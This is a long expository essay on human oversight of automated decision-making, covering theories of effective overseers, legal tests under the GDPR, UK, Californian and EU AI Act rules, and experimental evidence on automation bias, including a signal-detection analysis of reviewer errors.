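Tracking and tracing describe the whole system. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) instead ask what the overseer needs, assuming that the main aim of oversight is to reduce risk. They conclude that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

Causal power is the overseer's ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. What this requires depends on the job. Someone overseeing a factory robot may need a stop button, while a member of a university admissions committee may only need to be able to disregard the software's advice and report problems. A broken stop button gives no causal power, and neither does a procedure under which the overseer's objections are ignored by default.

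Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what an intervention would achieve. The overseer doesn't need perfect knowledge, but Nevada's referee would probably have too little. An hour of speech is roughly 9,000 words, which takes about 36 minutes to read, so in five minutes the referee could read about a seventh of the transcript.

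Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and carry it out. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. The overseer may have a working stop button and know when to press it, but not be paying attention when it is needed.

An overseer has fitting intentions if they want to do what the role is for. Nevada's plan may weaken those intentions. A referee who agrees with the software only has to sign the ruling, but one who disagrees has to revise it, and the agency then investigates the discrepancy. The investigation could reveal faults in the software, but it also gives a busy referee a reason to agree. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that designers can't stop people with bad intentions from overseeing badly, but that more satisfying work may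 make good intentions more likely.

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together are enough for moral responsibility. A referee who has the time, knowledge and power to review a ruling but signs it out of indifference is responsible for the result but ineffective. A referee who cares but has no time to read the file is neither effective nor fully responsible. If the agency still puts that referee's name on the ruling, it can blame the referee for a decision that nobody effectively oversaw.

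*Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment involving a drone crash. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, than those who had one. This suggests that having a meaningful choice affects how responsible overseers feel, which may differ from how well they prevent crashes.

The four conditions are useful for diagnosing why an overseer failed but less useful for predicting success, because they require "sufficient" knowledge and power without specifying how much. An agency could test its oversight by planting known errors among the rulings and counting how many the referees correct.

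### Oversight as an organisation's task

One overseer will seldom meet all four conditions for every kind of risk, so Susanne Gaube, Markus Langer, Tim Miller and colleagues treat oversight as work that an organisation divides among several people. *Keeping an Eye on AI* defines human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Overseers monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law requires it. Their work is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe.

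The definition requires oversight to be deliberate, so a colleague who happens to notice a mistake doesn't count. An organisation has to assign people to oversight and train them. The definition also makes harm the measure of oversight, so an agency can't prove that its oversight works by counting how many rulings its referees opened or changed.

The framework separates a task layer from an oversight layer. In a benefits agency, the task layer consists of the job of deciding claims, the software, the staff who use it and the rules they work under. The oversight layer consists of the job of reducing the risks, the people who do it, any tools they use (such as a dashboard) and the way the agency organises their work. One person can have a role in both layers. A referee belongs to the task layer when using the software to write a ruling, and to the oversight layer when checking the software's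 output for errors.

The oversight layer usually needs at least three layers of its own:

- **Real-time oversight** deals with single outputs. A referee corrects the roofer's refusal before it goes out.
- **Systemic oversight** deals with patterns. An analyst finds that the software refuses most people who resigned over safety, and developers retrain it.
- **Compliance oversight** enforces laws and contracts. An officer uses claimants' complaints to order a change.

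These layers depend on one another. The referee can help the roofer but can't retrain the model, and the analyst may never hear about her unless the referee reports the case. People can also miss a warning in front of them, so *Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes between having information, noticing it and interpreting it correctly. In 2017, the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship, and ten sailors died. A display showed which station was steering, but Crootof and colleagues report that the text was so small that neither of two helmsmen realised the wrong station had control.

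The framework also describes three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to be effective. In a handover, people take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence, so they have to know what is going on before they take control. Error detection requires people to notice when a system that still appears to work has gone wrong, and to decide whether to override it. Synergy requires them to correct the system's mistakes without overriding its good decisions, and to do this well enough that people and software together do better than either would alone.

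Suppose the software gets 100 of 1,000 claims wrong. A referee corrects 60 of those but spoils 20 rulings that were right, which leaves 60 errors, fewer than the software made alone. There is synergy if the referee would have made 150 errors without the software, but not if the referee would have made only 50. In the second case, the agency has given up accuracy for speed. A referee who corrected 60 rulings but spoiled 80 would do more harm than good, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters apparently did.

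Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the software proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 95 per cent. If the set contains only "approve", the software approves the claim. If it contains "approve" and "modify", the referee chooses between those two. In tests on certain tasks, people decided more accurately when they could choose only from such a set. However, the referee loses some causal power, since they can't choose a right answer that the software has left out.

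*Keeping an Eye on AI* also turns the framework into a form for organisations to fill in, and applies it to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, the form revealed that two official overseers might each rely on the other. The exercise didn't measure whether filling in the form reduces harm.

### The case against requiring a human

All of this assumes that adding a person is worthwhile, as many governments have already decided it is. *The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States among those that endorse human review of important AI decisions. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, observes that no jurisdiction has defined such a right precisely. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, he finds each possible justification for it inadequate.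 He would rather people insisted on better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

The case against a right to human review is strong even on the purposes that review is meant to serve, which are accuracy, explanation and dignity. If referees get 100 rulings in 1,000 wrong and software gets 50 wrong, a claimant whose case goes to a referee faces twice the risk of a wrong ruling. A referee may also give a tidy explanation that had little to do with the decision. Making a penniless person wait three months for a human hearing isn't obviously more respectful than paying her correctly the same afternoon.

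Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm vs. Algorithm*, add that critics often use the wrong baseline. Government already runs on "human algorithms", the processes in officials' brains and the procedures they use to decide together. These are arguably more complex than digital algorithms and more open to abuse. Coglianese's *A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning* lists limited memory, fatigue and ageing among the physical limits of human decision-makers. An official who can't explain a hunch is also opaque, and can't be rerun on 10,000 test cases as software can. Coglianese and Lai want agencies to ask in each case whether people or software would work better, and to automate only where software would demonstrably improve on current practice.

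Coglianese (2023), in *Law and Empathy in the Automated State*, gives an example of a task that human experts did poorly. The US Veterans Administration adopted an AI system to predict which veterans were at high risk of suicide, because it did this better than experienced psychiatrists. One of the agency's psychiatrists said the experts were "no good at it".

Coglianese also thinks software can make government more accountable. A legislature that delegates a programme to thousands of officials can't be sure that they will all follow its wishes, and some may shirk or take bribes. Software pursues the objective its designers give it, and they have to state that objective precisely. He accepts that some AI systems are hard to explain but compares them to thermometers. An inspector who fines a company for storing food too warm has to show that the thermometer is accurate, not explain how it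 works.

The comparison is less convincing for a benefits ruling, because no instrument can check whether the roofer had good cause to resign the way one thermometer can check another. Coglianese suggests validating an AI system by comparing its results with those of the existing process. But if tired referees make the existing decisions, software that matches them perfectly reproduces their mistakes. His argument about accountability also depends on designers who answer to the public and set proper objectives. When a vendor chooses the settings and keeps them secret, automation may only move the opportunity for abuse from many officials to a few designers.

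Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, think two popular arguments for automation are far too optimistic when the decisions are about people. One is that humans decide so badly that machines must be better, and the other is that machines will improve human decisions. Their warning also applies to advocates of human oversight, who often assume that a person and a machine will do better together. But Coglianese and Lai's approach doesn't depend on optimism, because an agency that compares its staff with a machine may find that the staff do better.

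### Justice in the individual case

Comparing error rates can't settle the matter if people are also owed a certain kind of decision. *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (Binns, 2022) defends this view by appealing to individual justice, which means assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. Binns argues that only human judgement can meaningfully provide this.

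A statistical model generalises. Suppose it refuses the roofer's claim because 80 per cent of people with similar records had no good cause to resign. The percentage may be correct, and over many claims the model may make fewer errors than a referee. But its answer depends on what other people did, whereas a referee can ask her what happened on the roof. Better data wouldn't remove this objection. In *Beyond "Fairness"*, Sabera similarly argues that predictive tools in criminal justice infringe a person's right to be treated as an individual, even if reforms make them fairer.

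But referees generalise too. A referee who has heard 500 roofers will be quicker to believe or doubt the next one. Individual justice can also conflict with consistency, since two referees who each consider a case on its merits may reach opposite results. A language model that reads the roofer's statement can take the missing harness into account, which an older model with a fixed list of variables could not. If individual justice only meant taking account of unusual facts, software could increasingly provide it.

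Binns's position is therefore strongest if individual justice requires somebody to consider the claimant's situation, as well as a result that fits it. The argument is then about respect as well as accuracy, and a referee who signs after five minutes may fail to show that respect, just as software does. Human consideration also matters more for some decisions than others. Deciding whether the roofer had "good cause" requires judgement, but checking whether she has worked the minimum number of weeks only requires counting. A claimant loses little if software does the counting, provided that she can correct the record.

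Even Coglianese, who welcomes more automation, thinks that an automated state could lack human empathy. He wants people to still be able to speak to an official and have their predicament acknowledged. In *How AI can Learn from the Law*, Cohen, Babic and Gerke (2023) suggest rationing human attention by letting AI decide first and bringing in human experts on appeal. A referee with 100 hours to review 1,000 claims has six minutes for each. If AI decides first and only 50 people appeal, the referee has two hours for each appeal.

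However, this gives individual justice only to people who appeal, and those with the strongest cases may not appeal. The roofer might assume the computer's ruling is legally correct, or be too busy looking for work to file the papers. Like Cigna, the agency would learn of few of the errors in the other 950 rulings unless it rechecked a sample.

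## What does the law require of the human overseer?

Laws on automated decisions require the human overseer to have enough knowledge, the authority to change the result and a real chance of changing it. They rarely specify how much time the overseer must have, even though a referee deciding an appeal may be able to read the whole transcript in two hours but not in five minutes.

Most of these laws protect individuals, so they don't cover much of what the invoice company has delegated. A supplier can't use them to demand a human decision on its invoice, but the clerk may be able to demand one about her job. Suppose software ranks the clerks, puts her last and recommends ending her contract. A manager with 40 such recommendations on his screen clicks "confirm" on each. Her rights depend partly on whether the manager or the software legally counts as having made the decision to dismiss her.

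### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may make such a decision only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

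These protections apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so the clerk loses all of them if her manager's click counts as a human decision. European regulators tried to prevent this in guidance adopted in 2018. Under that guidance, a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The clerk's manager has the authority, but he probably doesn't meet the other requirements if his screen shows only her rank.

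### When a score is already the decision

In *SCHUFA* (case C-634/21), which the EU's Court of Justice decided in December 2023, the software and the human belonged to different companies. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt. A lender refused a loan to an applicant after receiving a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score, but SCHUFA kept the details secret. It argued that it had made no decision, because the lender chose whether to lend.

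The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to a refusal. SCHUFA's argument would have left a gap in the law, since only the lender would have been making a decision, and it could not have explained a calculation that only SCHUFA understood.

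The test in the ruling is how much the score influences the decision, so a lender can't avoid Article 22 merely by employing a loan officer. But influence is hard to measure. Suppose a lender refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with poor scores. If its officers would have refused 97 of them without seeing a score, the score may have changed almost nothing. If they would have refused only 60, it changed at least 38 decisions. The refusal rate is the same in both cases, but the lender could tell them apart by having officers decide a sample of applications before they see the scores.

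The ruling is also awkward when a scoring tool is accurate, because the lender then has every reason to follow the score, and doing so makes the score a regulated decision. That seems right if the law is meant to let applicants challenge whatever determines the result, but less sensible if it is meant to protect them from bad decisions.

### The drivers against Uber and Ola

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in Uber's decisions to deactivate several drivers' accounts was little more than symbolic. Uber's software had flagged the drivers for suspected fraud. The company said that a specialist team of its employees had examined the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. In a parallel case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to automated deductions from drivers' earnings.

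After these rulings, a company that says a person made the decision will probably have to show what that person did. A second reviewer adds little if both reviewers saw only the fraud signal. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine on Uber to decisions covered by Article 22.

A dismissed driver can't see how the review team handled the case, so the right to request one's own data matters too. Uber drivers have used such requests to defend their rights as workers (Turki, 2026, *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*). Without this right, a driver may have no evidence that the human review was a formality.

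### What regulators expect of a reviewer

The EDPS paper on human oversight, published in September 2025, defines the terms that lawyers argue about, though it doesn't offer a legal interpretation. Oversight is "meaningful" if the person takes an active part that improves the system's decisions, and "effective" if their involvement has a tangible benefit, such as preventing harm. The definitions overlap heavily, and both set a higher standard than the 2018 guidance, which a competent reviewer who considers everything would meet even if they made the decision worse.

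The paper is most useful on the assumptions behind weak oversight. For example, organisations tend to assume that their systems will hand unusual cases to a person, but many systems have no way to do so. The EDPS says a system that assesses welfare claims, for instance, should alert an official if income records contradict what the claimant declared. It also wants systems to provide a confidence level and an explanation of how they reached each result. These are partly demands on the designer, because a reviewer can't use information that the system doesn't provide.

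The EDPS says organisations should presume some advice to be automated, and gives the example of a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to predict reoffending. Officers made the final decision on what to do with a suspect, but they often followed the tool.

In 2025 the Dutch data protection authority consulted on practical guidance for organisations on meaningful human intervention. It covers the reviewer, the technology, the work process and the organisation's governance. Time pressure, lack of knowledge or an unclear screen can each make a review meaningless. The guidance fits the clerk's case, where the manager may be competent and conscientious but somebody else decided that he would receive 40 recommendations and see only a rank for each.

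### Whether Article 22 has changed

As of early December 2026, Article 22 of the GDPR is still in force as originally written. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The EU has adopted the part of the package that amends the AI Act, but the separate part that amends the GDPR is "not yet law", according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

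AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian employees' interests in Brussels, objects that the Commission wants to abandon the general ban on solely automated decisions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warns that such decisions could become the default in employment and credit, with human intervention reduced to a formality. It also objects to a proposal that would let organisations refuse, delay or charge for some requests for personal data. The proposal would make it harder for people like the Uber drivers to find out how a company reached its decision.

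The member states' governments, negotiating through the Council of the EU, have been more cautious. The Council's explanatory note from April 2026, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a compromise that keeps the prohibition and its limited exemptions, but clarifies one exemption so that a company could claim an automated decision was necessary for a contract even if a human could also have made it. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, thinks this is the Commission's most useful clarification, but complains that the Council's draft of May 2026 moved it to a recital, an explanatory passage that is not binding in the way the articles are.

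The governments agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks on a final text can begin only once the European Parliament also has a position (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament's position in February, so Article 22 can't change before 2027.

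### Employers who thought they were deciding

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now let software alone make most decisions that significantly affect people, if they inform those people, let them respond and contest the decision, and offer human intervention. Stricter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

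The new Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". In *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of its report on recruitment, the UK's privacy regulator, the ICO, says involvement is meaningful if a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. The ICO says its guidance had long required this and the Act only makes it explicit. The ICO was still consulting on new draft guidance when the report appeared.

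The ICO asked employers how they used automated recruitment tools, and most believed that the tools only supported their decisions. They said that hiring managers reviewed each candidate's score and decided themselves whom to take forward. But the ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of weaker candidates. It concluded that the employers were in practice making solely automated decisions.

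In one of the ICO's case studies, a tool marks job candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review everyone but concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. If 300 of 400 applicants are marked red and the manager spends two seconds on each, rejecting them all takes ten minutes. The ICO would call those rejections solely automated decisions, even if the manager reads the green applications carefully.

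The ICO, the regulator, based this finding on discussions with employers, not a random sample of hiring decisions, so "most" may not hold for British employers in general. It also cites a survey by Zinc, a company that checks job applicants' backgrounds, in which 37 per cent of 1,000 HR and recruitment professionals said they automated rejections entirely. Those respondents knew they were automating, whereas the ICO's more worrying finding was about employers who didn't realise they were.

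The ICO also rejects the argument that a human was involved because managers or psychologists helped to design the scoring. They did so long before anyone applied and couldn't alter a particular candidate's result. This is stricter than Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory, in which an earlier choice can be enough for meaningful control. The two views are compatible, however, because the designers may be responsible for a candidate's rejection without having considered that candidate.

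An employer that fails the test can either make sure that somebody properly considers every candidate, including those marked red, or admit that the software decides and provide the safeguards.

### California's three conditions

The rules from California's privacy regulator define human involvement more precisely than the other laws do. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

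In California, a human counts as involved in a decision only if the reviewer knows how to interpret and use the software's output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. The second condition is the most demanding. If the law required only authority and competence, the clerk's manager could argue that he met the test because he was able to reject any recommendation. California also requires him to study each recommendation, along with information other than the rank, such as the kinds of invoice the clerk had handled.

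If the reviewer does not meet the legal requirements, the business must tell people about the technology before using it, explain on request how it used the technology, and in many cases let them opt out. The business can often avoid offering the opt-out by letting people appeal to someone with the power to overturn the decision.

### The reward for a nominal human

The European, British and Californian rules are drafted to take effect when no human is involved, so an organisation can escape them by adding one. If a lender makes 10,000 decisions a month, an employee who clicks "confirm" every two seconds can get through them in under six hours, while ten-minute reviews would take about 1,667 hours. If a regulator can't tell the difference, a lender that does the longer reviews spends 300 times as much staff time for the same legal result.

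Applicants may end up worse off with a nominal human reviewer than if the lender had openly automated everything. They get no real review, and they lose the explanation and the way to contest the result that open automation would have given them. Ben Green, who surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, similarly argues that such policies can legitimise flawed systems.

Lawmakers can define human involvement more strictly, as California has, but somebody still has to check what reviewers do. Click times would expose an employee who confirms a decision in two seconds, but a company could easily make staff wait before confirming. Records of which documents reviewers opened and how often they caught planted errors would be harder to fake.

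Another approach is to ask how much the software influenced the decision, as the Court of Justice did in *SCHUFA*. In April 2025 the White House budget office adopted a version of this test for US federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21, which treats AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. This can apply whether or not a person oversees the decision, so having an official sign off does not exempt the system. The agency must test the system in advance, assess its impact, monitor it, train the staff who use it and arrange suitable human oversight. It must also offer affected people a timely human review where appropriate. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements in particular cases.

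Colorado also bases coverage on how much a system influences a decision. Its 2024 act covered AI that was a substantial factor in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. The legislature delayed the act until June 2026, and in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law applies to technology that materially influences such decisions, and it gives people a route to human review of unfavourable ones.

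Under tests of influence, an organization cannot avoid the law by adding a nominal human, but it can still dispute the meaning of words such as "principal" and "materially". An employer could say that a score was only one of ten factors, even if the other nine never changed a result.

### The AI Act's overseer

The EU's AI Act mostly avoids the problem by basing its duties on what a system is for. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including recruiting staff, evaluating workers and assessing people's credit. Software that ranks clerks and recommends dismissals falls within that list whether or not a manager confirms the result. The Act exempts systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only prepare material for a human assessment, unless they profile people.

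Two articles, as adopted in 2024, set out the human's role. Article 14 is mainly addressed to the provider, the company that develops the system. It must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. In particular, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output in place of one's own checking
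- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which the European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted in July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to appoint authorities.

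Some systems will be exempt for longer. If a provider puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. The provider can keep selling new copies of an unchanged design without triggering them. An employer could buy a ranking tool in 2029 and have no duties to its overseers under Article 26, as long as the provider first sold that model in 2027 and has not significantly changed its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

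The European Parliament and Council of the EU also weakened a general duty to educate staff about AI. Organisations must still take measures to support their staff's understanding, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The duty in Article 26 to choose competent overseers is stricter but covers only high-risk systems.

The main tests compare as follows.

| Test | Knowledge | Authority | Time | Chance of a different result |
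|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, under the 2018 guidance | Competence, and all the relevant data | Can change the decision | Not specified | The review must be more than a token gesture |
| UK, as the ICO reads it | Competence | Authority and discretion to alter the decision | Not specified | Real influence before the decision takes effect |
| California | Can interpret the output, and analyses it with other relevant information | Can make or change the decision | Not specified | The reviewer must be free to act on the analysis |
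| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Competence, training and an understanding of the system's limits | Can override the output and stop the system | Not specified, though overseers must have "necessary support" | The overseer must be able to intervene, but need not assess every case |

The gap in the time column is understandable, because a minute may be enough to check whether somebody holds a driving licence but too short to judge a dismissal. But the gap lets the organisation decide how many cases a reviewer handles, which largely determines whether the reviewer can use the knowledge and authority that the law demands.

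### Knowing about a bias

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, find a related weakness in Article 14. It requires providers to make overseers aware of automation bias, but awareness doesn't remove the causes, including the system's design and the conditions in which people use it. The duty also falls on the provider, although the deployer controls most of those conditions. It is also unclear how an authority would prove that an overseer had been insufficiently aware. Laux and Ruschemeier question whether the law should regulate the risk of bias directly.

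The provider of the clerk's ranking software could respond to Article 14 by adding the message "Users may rely too heavily on these recommendations". The manager would then know about automation bias, but he would still have 40 ranked recommendations to get through before a meeting at eleven.

Awareness is only one item on Article 14's list. The system must also allow effective oversight as a whole, and a court might find that a screen showing only a rank doesn't allow it. The deployer's duty to provide "necessary support" might also include keeping caseloads manageable. But a court would have to interpret these general terms, and a manager can't tell from them how many cases are too many.

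Technical standards could supply the detail. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the postponement gives Europe's standards bodies time to finish writing them. Once the EU publishes a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider that follows it has met the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). This gives companies a strong reason to follow the standards even though they are voluntary.

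Laux and Ruschemeier want these standards to refer to current research on automation bias and to hold both providers and deployers accountable. A legislature would struggle to write rules that suit both credit checks and X-rays, or to revise them after each new experiment. A standard for recruitment tools could require the provider to test the tool with real recruiters, include some wrong recommendations, and report how many of these the recruiters caught.

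Standards have drawbacks too. Private bodies write them, often with heavy involvement from the companies that will have to follow them, and delays in writing them have already helped delay the law. The presumption of conformity covers the design of the system under Article 14 but not the deployer's duties under Article 26, so a provider could sell a well-designed system to an employer who gives reviewers ten seconds per candidate. The July 2026 amendments require the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26, which would be a natural place to address caseloads.

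## Can people catch the software's errors?

A lighter caseload helps only if a reviewer with enough time can tell the software's mistakes from its correct decisions. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes studying this ability with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse decisions based on unclear evidence.

The theory separates a person's sensitivity, which is how well they can tell wrong outputs from correct ones, from their threshold, which is how much evidence of an error they need before objecting. A plain accuracy figure combines the two. Langer and colleagues apply the same analysis to unfair outputs, although somebody must first choose a standard of fairness.

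### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose the invoice company's software clears 10,000 invoices for payment, and 2 per cent of them should have been held. A reviewer checks each one and catches 80 per cent of the bad invoices, but she also holds 10 per cent of the good ones.

| | She holds it | She pays it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad invoice | 160 (hits) | 40 (misses) | 200 |
| Good invoice | 980 (false alarms) | 8,820 | 9,800 |

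If software approves 10,000 invoices, 200 of them wrongly, and a reviewer holds 80% of the bad invoices and 10% of the good ones, she fixes 160 errors but creates 980. The company then makes 1,020 wrong decisions, up from 200 without her. Although she is eight times as likely to hold a bad invoice as a good one, she adds more errors than she removes because there are 49 good invoices for every bad one.

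To reduce the number of wrong decisions, she would have to hold fewer than 160 good invoices, which means a false-alarm rate below about 1.6 per cent. In general, if a share p of outputs is wrong, and the reviewer has a hit rate h and a false-alarm rate f, review reduces errors only if

hp > f(1 − p).

This treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which they seldom are. If a missed error costs k times as much as a false alarm, the condition becomes khp > f(1 − p). In the example, review saves money once a missed error costs a little over six times as much as a needless hold. If a bad payment costs €4,000 and a hold wastes €40 of staff time, the reviewer saves €640,000 and wastes €39,200. The company should keep her, even though it makes five times as many wrong decisions with her as without her. But if a needless hold leads an important supplier to stop deliveries, the company may be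 better off without the review.

She could also hold fewer invoices by raising her threshold. Psychologists measure sensitivity as d′ = Z(h) − Z(f), where Z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. Hers is 0.84 − (−1.28), or about 2.1. A higher threshold lowers both h and f but leaves d′ the same. On the theory's simplest assumptions, she makes the fewest wrong decisions at a threshold where she holds only about 19 good invoices but catches just 44 of the 200 bad ones. She then makes about 175 wrong decisions, compared with 200 if she approved every invoice.

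Telling a clerk to be more careful about overriding the software would help only slightly. To do much better, she needs to get better at telling the software's errors from its correct decisions, which usually requires better evidence. For example, she can't notice that a delivery note is forged if her screen doesn't show it.

A company that compares reviewers by accuracy alone can also pick the wrong one. OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, gives the example of two people who try to recognise faces they saw earlier. One gets 84 per cent right and the other 74 per cent, but both are equally good at distinguishing old faces from new ones (d′ = 2). The second person says "yes" more readily, and different instructions might be enough to eliminate the difference in accuracy.

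### The earlier record

Psychologists divide automation bias into two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the system gave no alert. In a commission error, the person follows a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested whether people catch an automated aid's errors in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, using students in a simple flight simulation. Some students had an aid that alerted them to events on their instruments, and others watched the instruments unaided. When the aid missed an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. When it recommended a wrong action, students followed it in about 65 per cent of cases, although their instruments showed that it was wrong.

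In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen asked people recruited online to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend or miss their court dates. People who saw a risk score predicted less accurately than the score alone, and they couldn't judge how accurate the score was. Seeing the scores also led them to raise their risk estimates for black defendants and lower them for white ones.

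Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* summarises a 2021 experiment by Sele and Chugunova, in which 292 students predicted other people's results in a maths test. The students were more willing to use an algorithm's estimates if they could adjust them, but their adjustments made the estimates less accurate. They were also less likely to adjust the estimates with the largest errors.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both when the people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is a difficulty for human oversight, since organisations often install software because it outperforms their staff. However, people with AI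 did better on average than people without it, so the results are stronger evidence against adding a reviewer to good software than against giving software to a reviewer.

### A discriminatory adviser

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a three-step experiment to test whether professionals would correct an AI that discriminated. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

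The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants for jobs and loans. The job task was to add up sets of four numbers for five minutes. For the loan, applicants received 100 units of play money, which an investment turned into 300, and chose how much to pay back. The play money was converted into real money at the end.

The researchers then trained random forests, a standard method that combines many simple decision trees, to predict who would do well. A "fair" version used each applicant's age, education, income and interview score. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

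In the summer of 2023, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in the two countries each made 12 choices between pairs of applicants. Of these, 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic AI. The researchers told the group with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants earned money according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

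| Advice | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | Bias disappeared | Bias remained |
| Generic AI | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

Participants followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one. Their own preferences influenced their choices about as much with an AI as without one.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a tendency to disregard software's advice, rather than automation bias. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Yet the generic AI reversed the direction of their gender bias. A small influence on each choice can do this if it nearly always favours the same group. A manager who rejects almost half of an AI's recommendations may reasonably feel independent of it.

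The experiment was a weak test of people whose job is to look for discrimination, because nobody asked the participants to look for it. Most would have earned more by following either AI on every choice, so the payment rewarded them for accepting discriminatory advice. These conditions resemble many real workplaces, however. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for guidance on when to override the AI.

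EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The results support this where oversight only means that a professional makes the final decision. They are weaker evidence about current AI, because the models were simple, the data come from 2023, and participants saw a table of grades. A language model that writes a paragraph about each applicant might influence professionals more, or give them more to disagree with.

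### Teachers, doctors and a label

People also miss many errors in work by other people. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a trial in which 203 reviewers of a scientific paper found about a third of ten major errors. In another trial, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 of nine errors. A fair test of automation bias therefore has to compare how people check software's work with how they check a colleague's.

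*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) made that comparison with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each saw a pupil's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10, which the researchers attributed at random to a colleague or to an AI. The exercise came with a list showing which of its five answers were correct, so the teachers could work out the proper mark. That mark was 8 for some teachers, so the 5 was too harsh, and 2 for others, so it was too lenient.

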